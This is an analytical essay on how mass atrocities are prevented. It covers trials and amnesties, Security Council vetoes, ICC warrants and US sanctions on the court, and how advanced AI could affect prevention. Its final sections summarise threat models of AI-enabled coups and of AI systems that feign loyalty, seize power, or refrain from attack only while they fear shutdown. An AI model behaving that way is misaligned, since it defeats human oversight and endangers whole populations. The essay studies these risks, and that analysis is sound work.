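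Rwanda's forces have also taken part in mass killing abroad. In 1996 they invaded what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo to break up refugee camps that the defeated Hutu forces were using as bases. The Rwandans and their Congolese allies then pursued the refugees across the country. A 2010 UN report described repeated massacres, including of women, children and the sick, with probably several tens of thousands of victims. It said a court might find that some of the attacks were genocide. Rwanda rejected the report, and no court has tried a Rwandan commander for these killings. Rwanda invaded again in 1998 and later backed the M23 rebels.

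Rwandan leaders say these interventions are needed to stop the genocide's perpetrators and their heirs from returning. The threat was real in 1996, but leaders have used the same argument for almost thirty years, and many of the interventions' victims had nothing to do with the genocide. A count of mass killings that governments commit inside their own borders would leave all of this out and make Rwanda look like a clear success.

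### Spain

After Francisco Franco's dictatorship, Spain chose amnesty, and politicians of left and right largely agreed to leave the past alone. According to the historian Paul Preston, about 200,000 people were murdered or executed away from the battlefield during the civil war of 1936–39, most of them by Franco's side, which executed some 20,000 more after it won. Franco ruled until he died in 1975. Two years later, parliament passed an amnesty that freed political prisoners and also protected the dictatorship's officials. The judge Baltasar Garzón tried to investigate Franco-era killings in 2008 and was later put on trial for exceeding his powers, though the court acquitted him. No Spanish court has convicted anyone for the dictatorship's killings.

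Democratic Spain had no new civil war or mass killing, though Basque separatists killed hundreds of people and officers attempted a coup in 1981. Trials are evidently not always necessary, then. But Spain had other advantages. The worst killing was almost forty years in the past when the amnesty passed, the country had grown much richer, and its leaders wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies.

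Spain granted an amnesty and Rwanda held trials, but in both countries one side won the war outright and ruled for decades while its enemies had no army at home. That may explain better than the amnesty or the trials why neither country had a second mass killing. Many civil wars end in a settlement that leaves both sides with armed supporters, as in Burundi. Trying one side's leaders is riskier in such countries, and the Spanish and Rwandan cases are little help in deciding whether to do it.

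## States and leaders the rules do not reach

Rwanda's rulers won their war and kept Western aid for most of the next thirty years, and no court has tried their commanders for the massacres in Congo. Critics of the prevention regime conclude from such cases that it binds only the weak. This is nearly right for leaders in office, since no international court has imprisoned the sitting leader of a powerful state or of a protected client (a government or armed group that a powerful state shields from sanction). But many weak suspects also escape, and some leaders have been imprisoned after they lost power.

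### Legal and informal ways out

States can legally escape the rules in three ways. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions, peacekeeping missions and referrals to the ICC. A state can decline to join the ICC, as DW notes the United States, Russia and China have done. India has not joined either, and more than half of the world's people live in non-member countries. A member can also withdraw by giving a year's notice.

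The International Criminal Court can prosecute officials of non-member states for crimes they commit on a member's territory. The UN Security Council can also refer a non-member to the court, as it did with Sudan and Libya, so a non-member that wants to avoid referral needs an ally with a veto. At American insistence, both referrals exempted people from other non-member states who were serving there in authorised operations.

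A patron can protect a client informally, without a vote, by supplying weapons, buying the client's oil or gold, or persuading other governments not to raise the subject.

### Vetoes

| Who vetoed | Subject | Drafts | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, ten times with China | Syria, from 2011 | 18 | Western governments wanted to topple Syria's government |
| United States | A truce or humanitarian pauses in Gaza, October 2023 to September 2025 | 6 | The drafts were too lenient on Hamas or would upset talks on freeing hostages |
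| Russia | Its invasion of Ukraine and annexations there, 2022 | 2 | It was protecting people in eastern Ukraine |
| Russia and China | Repression in Myanmar, 2007, and Zimbabwe, 2008 | 2 | These were internal affairs |
| Russia | Commemorating the Srebrenica genocide, 2015 | 1 | The draft was one-sided |
| Russia | Protecting civilians in Sudan, 2024 | 1 | That was the Sudanese government's job |

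Most of these vetoes protected another government. Only the two on Ukraine concerned the vetoing state's own conduct. Russia and China also vetoed two American drafts on Gaza, saying the drafts did not clearly demand a ceasefire. Britain and France have not vetoed anything since 1989.

Counting vetoes is a crude way to measure how well the veto protects governments. Western governments repeatedly put draft resolutions on Syria to a vote, partly to embarrass Russia, which raised Russia's veto count. Diplomats often drop drafts they expect to fail, so the most reliable protection does not appear in the voting record. For example, the Security Council has never voted on Xinjiang.

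### Xinjiang

In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in the far western region of Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. China called the report disinformation. It says the camps were training centres to combat extremism and that everyone in them had left by the end of 2019.

That October, the United States, Britain and several other countries asked the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, to hold a debate on the report. The motion condemned nobody, and no state has a veto there, but the Council rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar, all with Muslim majorities, voted against it. The Gambia, which was suing Myanmar over the Rohingya at the time, abstained.

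The UN Human Rights Council rejected a debate on China by 19 votes to 17. The next day it voted by 17 to 6, with 24 abstentions, to appoint an expert to monitor human rights in Russia. China escaped a debate because more states were willing to vote against one. Some governments say they oppose debates about single countries on principle, but that alone does not explain why so few opposed the measure on Russia. No international court is likely to examine the evidence on China either, because China is outside the ICC and its reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention blocks a case at the ICJ.

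### Suspects and their backers

Until 2022 everyone the ICC had publicly accused of atrocity crimes was African. The suspects in the main cases fared very differently:

| Suspects | Powerful backer | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin and five other Russian officials and commanders | Russia itself | None in custody |
| Three former officials of South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia | Russia | None in custody |
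| Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant | United States | Neither in custody |
| Sudan's President Omar al-Bashir and two of his ministers | China, which bought Sudan's oil and sold it weapons | Sudan has not handed them over, though Bashir fell in 2019 |
| President Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast, his wife and an ally | None; French forces helped to defeat him | Two went on trial and were acquitted |
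| Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines | None willing to shield him | On trial |
| Six leaders of armed groups in eastern Congo | No permanent member, though Rwanda or Uganda backed some | Five reached The Hague; soldiers killed the sixth |
| Five commanders of the Lord's Resistance Army | None, though Sudan once armed the group | One convicted, three dead, Joseph Kony not caught |

None of the eleven people in the first three rows has appeared in court. But they make up only about a third of the 32 suspects at large in early 2026, so the court also struggles to catch people whom no great power protects.

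Holding office may matter as much as having a patron. While he was president, Bashir visited ICC members including Chad, Kenya, South Africa and Jordan, and none of them arrested him, though China did not have to threaten them. Governments seldom want to arrest a visiting head of state, whoever his allies are. Eight groups of suspects are too few to separate the effect of holding office from that of having a patron.

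### The warrants for Putin and Netanyahu

In March 2023 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Putin and his commissioner for children's rights, whom they suspect of unlawfully deporting children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Russia says it moved the children to keep them safe. It rejects the court's authority and has opened criminal cases against the prosecutor and judges.

The warrant has kept Putin from making some trips. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023 because South Africa would have been obliged to arrest him. But in September 2024 he visited Mongolia, an ICC member that depends on Russia for most of its fuel, and Mongolia gave him a state welcome. Human Rights Watch reports that ICC judges found Mongolia in breach of its obligations that October and referred it to the assembly of member states. The assembly took note of the decision and made non-cooperation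 a regular item on its agenda. In 2025 Putin visited Tajikistan, another member, which did not arrest him. The court criticised Tajikistan in March 2026, and by November Tajikistan had become the latest country to start withdrawing, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

In November 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on suspicion of using starvation as a method of warfare and of crimes against humanity in the Gaza war. Both men deny the accusations. The judges also issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, a Hamas commander who turned out to be dead. France suggested that Netanyahu might have immunity because Israel is not a member of the court. Hungary, a member, welcomed him in April 2025 and announced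 that it would leave. In July judges ruled that Hungary should have arrested him. Hungarian voters then replaced the government, and in 2026 the new parliament voted 133 to 37 to stay in the court, Newsday reports.

Netanyahu still travels freely to the United States, but his plane took a long detour around most of Europe on its way to New York in September 2025. The warrants therefore inconvenience both leaders, but there is no sign that they reduced the killing. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 44,000 deaths when the court issued the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, and more than 70,000 a year later. In Ukraine, the UN recorded more civilian deaths in 2025 than in 2024. The tolls might have been higher without the warrants, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

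### The American campaign against the court

The United States has done more than any other country to stop the court from pursuing its allies. It signed the Rome Statute in 2000, but President George W. Bush's administration withdrew the signature in 2002 because, the White House later said, it considered the powers of the court and its prosecutor too broad and unaccountable. Since then, American policy has depended on whom the court was pursuing. In 2020 Donald Trump's first administration sanctioned the prosecutor over an investigation that covered American conduct in Afghanistan. Joe Biden lifted those sanctions, and in 2023 he called the warrant for Putin justified, although Russia, like the United States, has never accepted the court's jurisdiction.

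Trump signed a new order in February 2025 in response to the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, according to JURIST's *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials* (2025). His administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, that month and four judges in June. It sanctioned two more judges and two prosecutors in August, according to Axios' *Trump administration imposes fresh sanctions on ICC officials* (2025). It added another two judges in December, according to the Associated Press' *Rubio hits 2 more International Criminal Court judges with sanctions* (2025). Such sanctions can freeze a person's American assets and bar them from entering the country.

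In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio extended the U.S. campaign against the International Criminal Court from the court's staff to the court itself and its members. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court’s Threat* (2026) listed visa bans, further sanctions, and closer scrutiny of countries that rely on American assistance but refuse to reject the court's authority over Americans. In August the United States sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane.

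On 9 October 2026 Rubio announced sanctions on the entire International Criminal Court (ICC). He said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." Lee (2026) reports in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* that the sanctions block any assets the court has in the United States and give American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it. They are due to take effect on 7 April 2027.

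Sanctions on the ICC itself could do much more damage than sanctions on its staff. Just Security's *Why the Trump Administration is Pushing States to Quit the ICC*, which strongly opposes the campaign, says that banks, airlines, insurers and technology companies might refuse to work with the court for fear of American penalties. After the sanctions on Khan, Microsoft reportedly cancelled his email account, and the court began moving to a European provider. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court as a whole.

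### Can the court try people from countries that never joined?

The U.S. State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026) objects on legal grounds to the court claiming authority over nationals of countries that have not consented by ratifying its treaty. The United States wants trials limited to nationals of the court's member countries.

As The Jerusalem Post's *ICC discusses planned US sanctions* explains, the Rome Statute gives the court jurisdiction over crimes that members' nationals commit anywhere and crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory. The territorial rule builds on a power that states already have. If an American kills someone in France, France can try him, or let the ICC try him, without US consent. The court must defer to genuine national investigations, so the United States could keep cases against its own nationals by genuinely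 investigating them.

The American argument is stronger for sitting leaders. Under international law, one country's courts generally can't try another country's serving head of state or government, so a member might be unable to give the ICC a power over foreign leaders that the member itself lacks. The ICC's appeal judges rejected this argument in 2019, in a case about Bashir's visit to Jordan. They held that such immunity does not apply before international courts, though many lawyers still disagree.

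The rule the United States wants would benefit Putin as much as Netanyahu. Russian commanders could attack Ukraine, which joined the ICC in 2025, without risking prosecution by the court. The present American campaign is mostly about Israel. Just Security notes that the only active ICC work the administration opposes concerns Israel, and that Trump interrupted Rubio at a cabinet meeting to say the aim was "trying to defend Bibi and various other people".

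### Who left, and who stayed

Seven of the court's 125 members have begun to withdraw. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced in 2025, before Rubio's campaign, that they would leave. Chad, Venezuela, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan have followed since July 2026. Chad decided to leave four days after an American official asked it by phone to reconsider its membership, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026).

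The seven have little in common with Washington apart from wanting to leave. The military governments called the court an instrument of "neocolonial repression", and Venezuelan officials have accused it of serving American imperialism. Several also have reason to fear the court. It is investigating Venezuela's security forces, for example. Only Burundi and the Philippines have completed a withdrawal. Both started the process after the prosecutor had begun to look into killings linked to their governments, but leaving did not protect Duterte.

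Most members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have not given in to American pressure so far. At the UN in September 2026, Trump urged countries to leave the court immediately. Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026) describes broad support for the court at the UN. The court's ten largest donors pay about 70% of its budget, and none of them is leaving. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) explains that the members moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and American visa restrictions.

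On 7 December the assembly unanimously agreed to create a contact group of up to eleven members, including the Netherlands, to seek relief from the sanctions. It did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political or military leaders (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). But the Jerusalem Post reports that several diplomats privately thought the member states could clarify the court's power over sitting leaders of non-member states, and that one idea would exempt soldiers sent on international missions. The member states may therefore save the court by giving up some of its authority over the people it has most trouble reaching.

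### Weapons for Sudan

Protection through weapons and money is harder to trace than a veto. The United Arab Emirates has been accused of sending weapons to the Rapid Support Forces through an airport in eastern Chad, and in early 2024 UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur found the accusations credible. The Emirates deny arming either side and say the flights carried humanitarian aid. In 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly supplied them. The Emirates rejected this conclusion too.

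Sudan's army has foreign suppliers too. Iran has reportedly sold it drones, and the Rapid Support Forces accuse Egypt of bombing their troops, which Egypt denies. UN investigators accuse the army of war crimes, but the army says it does not target civilians.

The Emirates are a regional power without a Security Council veto, but they host American troops and invest heavily in the United States. In January 2025 the American government declared that the Rapid Support Forces had committed genocide. It sanctioned their leader and seven companies based in the Emirates, but not the Emirati government. Four months later the United States approved about $1.4 billion in arms sales to the Emirates. No permanent member of the Council openly supports the militia, but several are unwilling to confront the Emirates. If the Emirates supply the militia, as alleged, this reluctance indirectly protects it.

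### Indonesia and East Pakistan

During the Cold War, there was no international criminal court to try foreign patrons of mass killing. American diplomats passed lists of Communist Party members to Indonesian officials during the massacres of 1965–66, and the embassy approved money for a group that was helping the army destroy the party. The diplomat who compiled the lists later said the names came from public sources, and former colleagues denied that the embassy had authorised him to hand them over. The army probably did not need the help to find its victims, but it had good reason to think that Washington approved. The Security Council never took up the killings.

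In March 1971 Pakistan's army began a campaign against Bengali nationalists in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Estimates of the dead range from a Pakistani inquiry's 26,000 to Bangladesh's official three million. President Richard Nixon was using Pakistan's ruler as a secret go-between with China. When American diplomats in Dhaka protested that their government had failed to denounce atrocities, Nixon kept his policy and had the senior diplomat there removed.

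India invaded in December, after about ten million refugees had crossed its border, and won in two weeks. Its ally the Soviet Union vetoed three draft resolutions calling for a ceasefire while Indian troops advanced. Those vetoes protected the invasion that ended the killing, so a veto does not always help the perpetrators. In 1972 China, Pakistan's ally, vetoed Bangladesh's admission to the UN. In 1974 Bangladesh gave up its plan to try Pakistani prisoners of war, and it was admitted to the UN the same year.

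Putin and Netanyahu can't travel wherever they like, as Indonesian and Pakistani leaders could after these killings, and that is a real change. But in both periods, patrons kept arming a client when they valued it more than they minded what it did.

### How long protection lasts

Supporters of the courts reply that protection is temporary. Serbia handed Slobodan Milošević to the Yugoslav tribunal in June 2001, less than nine months after he lost power and the day before a conference on foreign aid. He died before a verdict. Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, stepped down in 2003 and took refuge in Nigeria, which handed him over in 2006. A UN-backed court sentenced him to 50 years for helping rebels who committed atrocities in Sierra Leone. The Philippines surrendered Duterte after his family fell out with his successor.

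These three cases show that a leader can't count on staying safe, but other leaders have not been handed over. Suharto, who led Indonesia's army during the killings, ruled until 1998 and died ten years later without facing trial for them. Ethiopia's former dictator Mengistu Haile Mariam, once a Soviet client, fled to Zimbabwe, which refused to return him after an Ethiopian court convicted him of genocide. Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. None of the three leaders who were handed over had led a great power. The Allies tried the leaders of Germany and Japan only after total military defeat, which nuclear weapons make unlikely for today's great powers.

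A distant risk of arrest could still deter a leader if it is large enough. Suppose he has a chance h each year of losing both power and backing, a court then gets hold of him with probability q, and he discounts the future at a rate r. The prospect of punishment then weighs on him as much as an immediate chance of

q × h ÷ (h + r)

With q at 50%, h at 5% and r at 10%, this comes to about 17%, which would be just enough to deter the leader weighing a massacre in the earlier example. If he has only a 2% chance each year of losing power and backing, it falls to about 8%, and he goes ahead. So when protection is temporary, the threat of arrest still deters insecure rulers somewhat but has little effect on secure ones. A ruler who thinks a massacre will make him more secure may also expect it to reduce his risk of arrest.

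### What this means for the earlier findings

Most of the effects found so far come from places without strong protection from outside enforcement. All the ICC's investigations before 2016 were in Africa, so Dancy's estimate that they reduced killing is weak evidence about Russia, China or the United States. Jo and Simmons's result for governments that joined the court does not cover the most powerful states, which have not joined. The peacekeeping studies cover countries that admitted UN troops, and no permanent member of the Security Council has ever had to accept a UN mission with orders to protect civilians from its own army.

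The two studies that accounted for outside support (Cacciatori and Kivimäki; Jo and colleagues) both had less encouraging results where that support was strong, though neither is firm evidence.

There are still too few cases to estimate the effect on strong states. It may be small but not zero, since Putin and Netanyahu have both changed their travel plans. But pursuing a protected leader can also do harm in other countries, which a study of his own country would miss. If American sanctions over the warrant for Netanyahu disable the International Criminal Court in April 2027, militia leaders in Congo and Darfur will have less to fear.

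## What prevention depends on, and what advanced AI could take away

Each of the six channels of prevention relies on something a would-be killer needs or fears. Commanders want to stay out of prison, armies need soldiers, and most governments need foreign money. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers would free rulers from needing many of the people who can now restrain them. AI could also help investigators, peacekeepers and rival states. Nobody has measured either effect on mass killing, so both arguments rest mostly on reasoning about how states work.

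| Channel | What it needs | How AI could weaken it | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | A leader who could lose power and fears prison | Surveillance and automated forces prevent revolts | Better records link leaders to their orders |
| Expression | Followers who mind stigma and can refuse | Machines replace the followers | Machines refuse unlawful orders |
| Physical protection | Attackers who avoid fighting outside troops | Drones let them attack peacekeepers at little risk | Peacekeepers can watch more ground |
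| Pressure | Dependence on foreign money, arms and trade | An automated economy needs fewer partners | AI itself depends on scarce chips |
| Removal | Opponents able to defeat or arrest the perpetrators | One state or ruler gains an overwhelming lead | Weaker states can defend themselves more cheaply |
| Repair | Survivors, and a new government willing to hold trials | The perpetrators never lose power | Evidence is easier to preserve and search |

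### Leaders who could lose power

International courts have imprisoned leaders only after they lost office, so the threat of prosecution deters only leaders who think they might lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI could remove that worry. Besides votes, a state needs its people to pay taxes, staff its police and army, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator has to consider the risk of a coup or an uprising. With good enough AI, a government might predict unrest and stop it before it grew, using machines that would never change sides.

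Under the earlier formula for temporary protection, a leader with a 5% chance each year of losing both power and foreign backing would treat the prospect of arrest like an immediate 17% chance of punishment. If surveillance cut that 5% to 0.1%, he would treat it like a chance of about 0.5%, and hardly any sentence would be harsh enough to deter him.

But a leader who cannot be overthrown also has less reason to kill. In the first deterrence example, a massacre was worth 15 to the leader because it made him less likely to lose power. If AI had already reduced his chance of losing power to 1%, and a massacre would only halve it, the massacre would be worth 0.5. Sanctions that imposed a penalty of 5 would then be enough to stop him. This could prevent some massacres, since many governments have killed civilians to defeat a rebellion. It would not remove the motive of a ruler who wants to destroy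 a group as an end in itself, or who wants to remake society as the Khmer Rouge did.

A secure government might also confine people instead of killing them. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have picked out people for investigation using a data system that combines information from cameras, phones and checkpoints. If governments used better versions of such systems to imprison a whole group for decades, most of the harm would not appear in counts of mass killing.

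### Followers who can refuse

Expression depends on people who care what others think of them and whose cooperation the killers need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this need has always limited rulers. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Strikes would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace his allies too. Forethought warns that such a concentration of power could lead to atrocities.

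Suppose, using invented numbers, that a massacre requires 20 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If machines replace all but three of the officers, that chance rises to about 86%.

However, refusal by the people ordered to kill has been a poor safeguard against genocide. In 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in Poland offered to excuse any man who felt unable to shoot the Jews of the town of Józefów. About a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its security forces. This limit does not protect minorities excluded from those forces, such as the Rohingya. Automating the forces would therefore probably weaken protection against coups more than protection against massacres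 of minorities.

Automation could also remove some of the warning signs. Killers who need thousands of helpers have to recruit, arm and incite them, as the organisers of the Rwandan genocide did with militias and radio broadcasts. Outsiders can see these preparations and sometimes act on them. A government that already had armed machines for ordinary defence could prepare a massacre without recruiting, arming or inciting anyone.

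But soldiers also commit atrocities that nobody ordered, out of rage, fear or greed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines without such emotions might follow the laws of war better than people do. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, doubts this because machines may misread human behaviour and cannot grasp the value of a life. The first objection may weaken as AI improves. Neither argument settles what happens when the order itself is to kill civilians, in which case a more obedient force would make things worse.

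Most killing still requires many people, as at El Fasher, where militiamen carried out the massacres. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the military use of AI as a global phenomenon, but much of this use is software that helps people choose targets. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in only a few places.

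### Machines that refuse

AI systems could in principle refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers do. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave, train the models to follow those rules, and let independent groups test the models.

Some developers have published rules of this kind. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution that instructs its Claude models not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which serves a similar purpose, rules out using the company's models for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or mass surveillance.

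Human officers ordered to carry out a massacre each decide whether to obey, but copies of one AI model would in effect all make the same decision. If the model is successfully trained to refuse, an entire force might do so, but if the training fails or somebody has removed the safeguard, none of the machines would. Forethought therefore advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

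It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. Commanders may not trust a machine to judge whether an order is legal, especially during a war. And a machine that can overrule its commander might do so when the commander is right.

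A government can also refuse a developer's terms. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic declined, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Published rules are therefore a real safeguard against ordinary customers, but a much weaker one against a state that can choose another supplier or build its own system.

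### Peacekeepers, money and trade

Drones let militias fight peacekeepers at less risk. In December 2025, a drone strike on a UN base in Kadugli, Sudan, killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers. Such an attack doesn't require advanced AI, but autonomous drones would let a small group carry out more of them. The UN has used surveillance drones in eastern Congo since 2013, and AI could help a mission spot an approaching militia sooner. But in most of the attacks UN auditors examined, earlier warning would have helped only if troops had also been close enough and willing to act.

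Economic pressure works on governments that need something from abroad. A future AI-powered state could need its own people less, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such states tend to be less responsive to their people and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI companies could have the same effect in many more countries.

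The comparison is less useful for judging foreign pressure. An oil state needs fewer taxpayers but more foreign customers, so sanctions can still hurt it. Sanctions would have less effect on a country whose machines could make most of what it needed. No country is close to that, and AI has created a new kind of dependence, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. In November 2026 the United States moved to further restrict China's access to such chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China was ordering few of the less advanced chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, so its dependence on foreign chips may be temporary. Such dependence also restrains a government from mass killing only if the supplier is willing to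 use it that way, and patrons have seldom cut off even ordinary weapons.

### Defeat, arrest and trial

Eleven of the 43 largest atrocities since 1945 ended because someone defeated the perpetrators, which requires an opponent strong enough to win. Forethought argues that very fast progress in AI could give one country extreme dominance over all others. Whoever seized power there could then control much of the world, and might use AI to preserve his rule indefinitely. If he did, nobody could remove him and no later government could put him on trial.

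AI might instead help the weaker side, for example by making drones and other defences cheap enough for small states to buy. Which effect is stronger will depend on how widely countries share the technology.

Even where trials remain possible, autonomous weapons could create what Human Rights Watch calls an "accountability gap". These weapons use sensors to select and attack targets, without a person approving each attack. If one kills civilians unlawfully, it cannot meaningfully be punished. The law can hold a commander responsible for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But he may be unable to foresee what a machine will do, and he cannot punish it afterwards. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult, partly because American law protects many defence contractors.

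This gap matters less for mass atrocities than for battlefield mistakes. Human Rights Watch accepts that people who use an autonomous weapon clearly intending to kill unlawfully would probably be criminally liable. A president who ordered machines to destroy a minority would be as guilty as one who ordered soldiers to do it, and would have fewer subordinates to blame. The difficulty would be proving that he gave the order, because governments could claim that a massacre was a malfunction, just as they deny controlling militias.

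Advanced AI would also change the evidence available to prosecutors, who have relied on soldiers who confessed or testified against their superiors. Machines that replace soldiers may keep exact logs of their orders, but the government holds the logs and can erase or falsify them. Realistic fake videos also make it easier to dismiss genuine ones. But AI can search satellite images and phone footage far faster than human investigators can, which might speed up cases that would otherwise take decades. Better detection would do less to stop killing in progress, since monitors warned about El Fasher for more than a year without preventing the killings there.

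### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The United States and others opposed a specific mandate for such negotiations.

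Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description seems more accurate, because the text commits nobody to a rule and gives every member a veto over the result.

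Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, without the states that object, as others did for landmines in 1997. Human Rights Watch wants talks in a forum that decides by vote. Such a treaty might stigmatise the weapons and make them harder to buy. But like the Rome Statute, it would probably not bind the strongest military powers.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In September, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But neither side has explained how the promise on human control would work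 (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Even if both countries kept this promise, it would do little to prevent atrocities. It could stop a machine from starting a war by mistake, but a ruler who orders a massacre already provides the human involvement it requires. Such a ruler is restrained by needing many other people to agree, and one person giving an order to ten thousand machines would satisfy Bessent's wording. The promise also concerns major military operations, so it might not cover domestic policing or a campaign of many small killings.

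### Three kinds of actor

How much of the prevention regime survives depends on who has the power. A state that still has strong rivals would need trade and allies, and would have to fear defeat. The regime could therefore influence it about as much as it does now, which is little if the state is a great power or has one as a patron. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivalry also pushes governments to automate, because those that rely on people may fall behind. Competition could thus preserve foreign restraints on a state while weakening its own citizens' influence over it.

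A ruler without rivals, at home or abroad, would escape nearly all six channels. No court could punish him, no army could defeat him, and he would not need anyone's money. He might still treat people well, because he wanted to or because he cared how they would remember him. The only other limit would be any orders his AI systems had learned to refuse. Institutions could help only beforehand, by making it harder for anyone to gain that much power.

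An AI system might also pursue aims that no human gave it. Forethought suggests that this could follow a human coup, if the AI systems that helped a ruler take power were only pretending to be loyal and later took it from him. The law offers little protection against this, because the ICC can try only human beings, and the threat of prison or shame may not deter an AI system.

Deterrence does not strictly require fear, though, because the earlier formula only compares losses with gains. It could apply to any system that plans ahead and pursues goals. Such a system might refrain from an attack if it expected people to notice and then shut it down or change its goals. It might also need people for a time to run power stations and make chips. Both restraints would weaken as the system became harder to shut down and robots took over the work. Expression would have to happen during training, when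 developers try to give the system values that rule out killing. Preventing atrocities by AI would then depend mainly on engineers and their regulators, with little role for the courts and peacekeeping forces created since 1945.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Officials might rely on AI advice more and more until elections and laws had little effect. They point out that even the systems that carried out past genocides depended on people, who kept some influence over them. Those systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated state might not depend on people in this way, so it might survive without meeting their needs.

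### Whether power stays divided

All of this could be too pessimistic if many countries and companies keep access to similar AI. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because different actors could keep each other in check. But it expects capabilities to become concentrated because training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could widen a leader's advantage, and governments may merge projects for security. So far, new capabilities have usually spread to competitors within months, and the United States and China are still competing for the lead. This is evidence against concentration up to now, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research.

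The slower scenario also assumes that AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, observes that such accounts combine these two trends, but the combination is contestable. Mass unemployment or a serious accident could provoke a backlash that interrupts AI progress while voters, workers and soldiers still have the power to demand changes.

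Dividing power among states would not be enough to prevent mass killing. Rival superpowers shielded mass killers during the Cold War, and India and Vietnam ended atrocities in neighboring countries mainly for their own reasons. If AI power stayed spread among states, outsiders could still help victims, but this would not make them more willing to do so.

Governments could also make new rules after a catastrophe, as they did after 1945, but only if people who want those rules still have power. If AI could help a ruler stay in office indefinitely, governments would have to make the rules before a catastrophe.

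In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set a precedent by banning lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. They did so by consensus, in the same forum that has now put off rules on autonomous weapons until at least 2028. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas Russia and the United States both want freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

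## How the record should change estimates of future suffering

Past atrocities are part of the case for taking suffering risks seriously, so evidence that states have learned to prevent such atrocities should lower estimates of those risks. With invented but reasonable inputs, the reduction is about 5% to 38%. It shrinks or disappears if an estimate already uses data from recent decades, or if most of the expected suffering would come from actors that no institution can reach.

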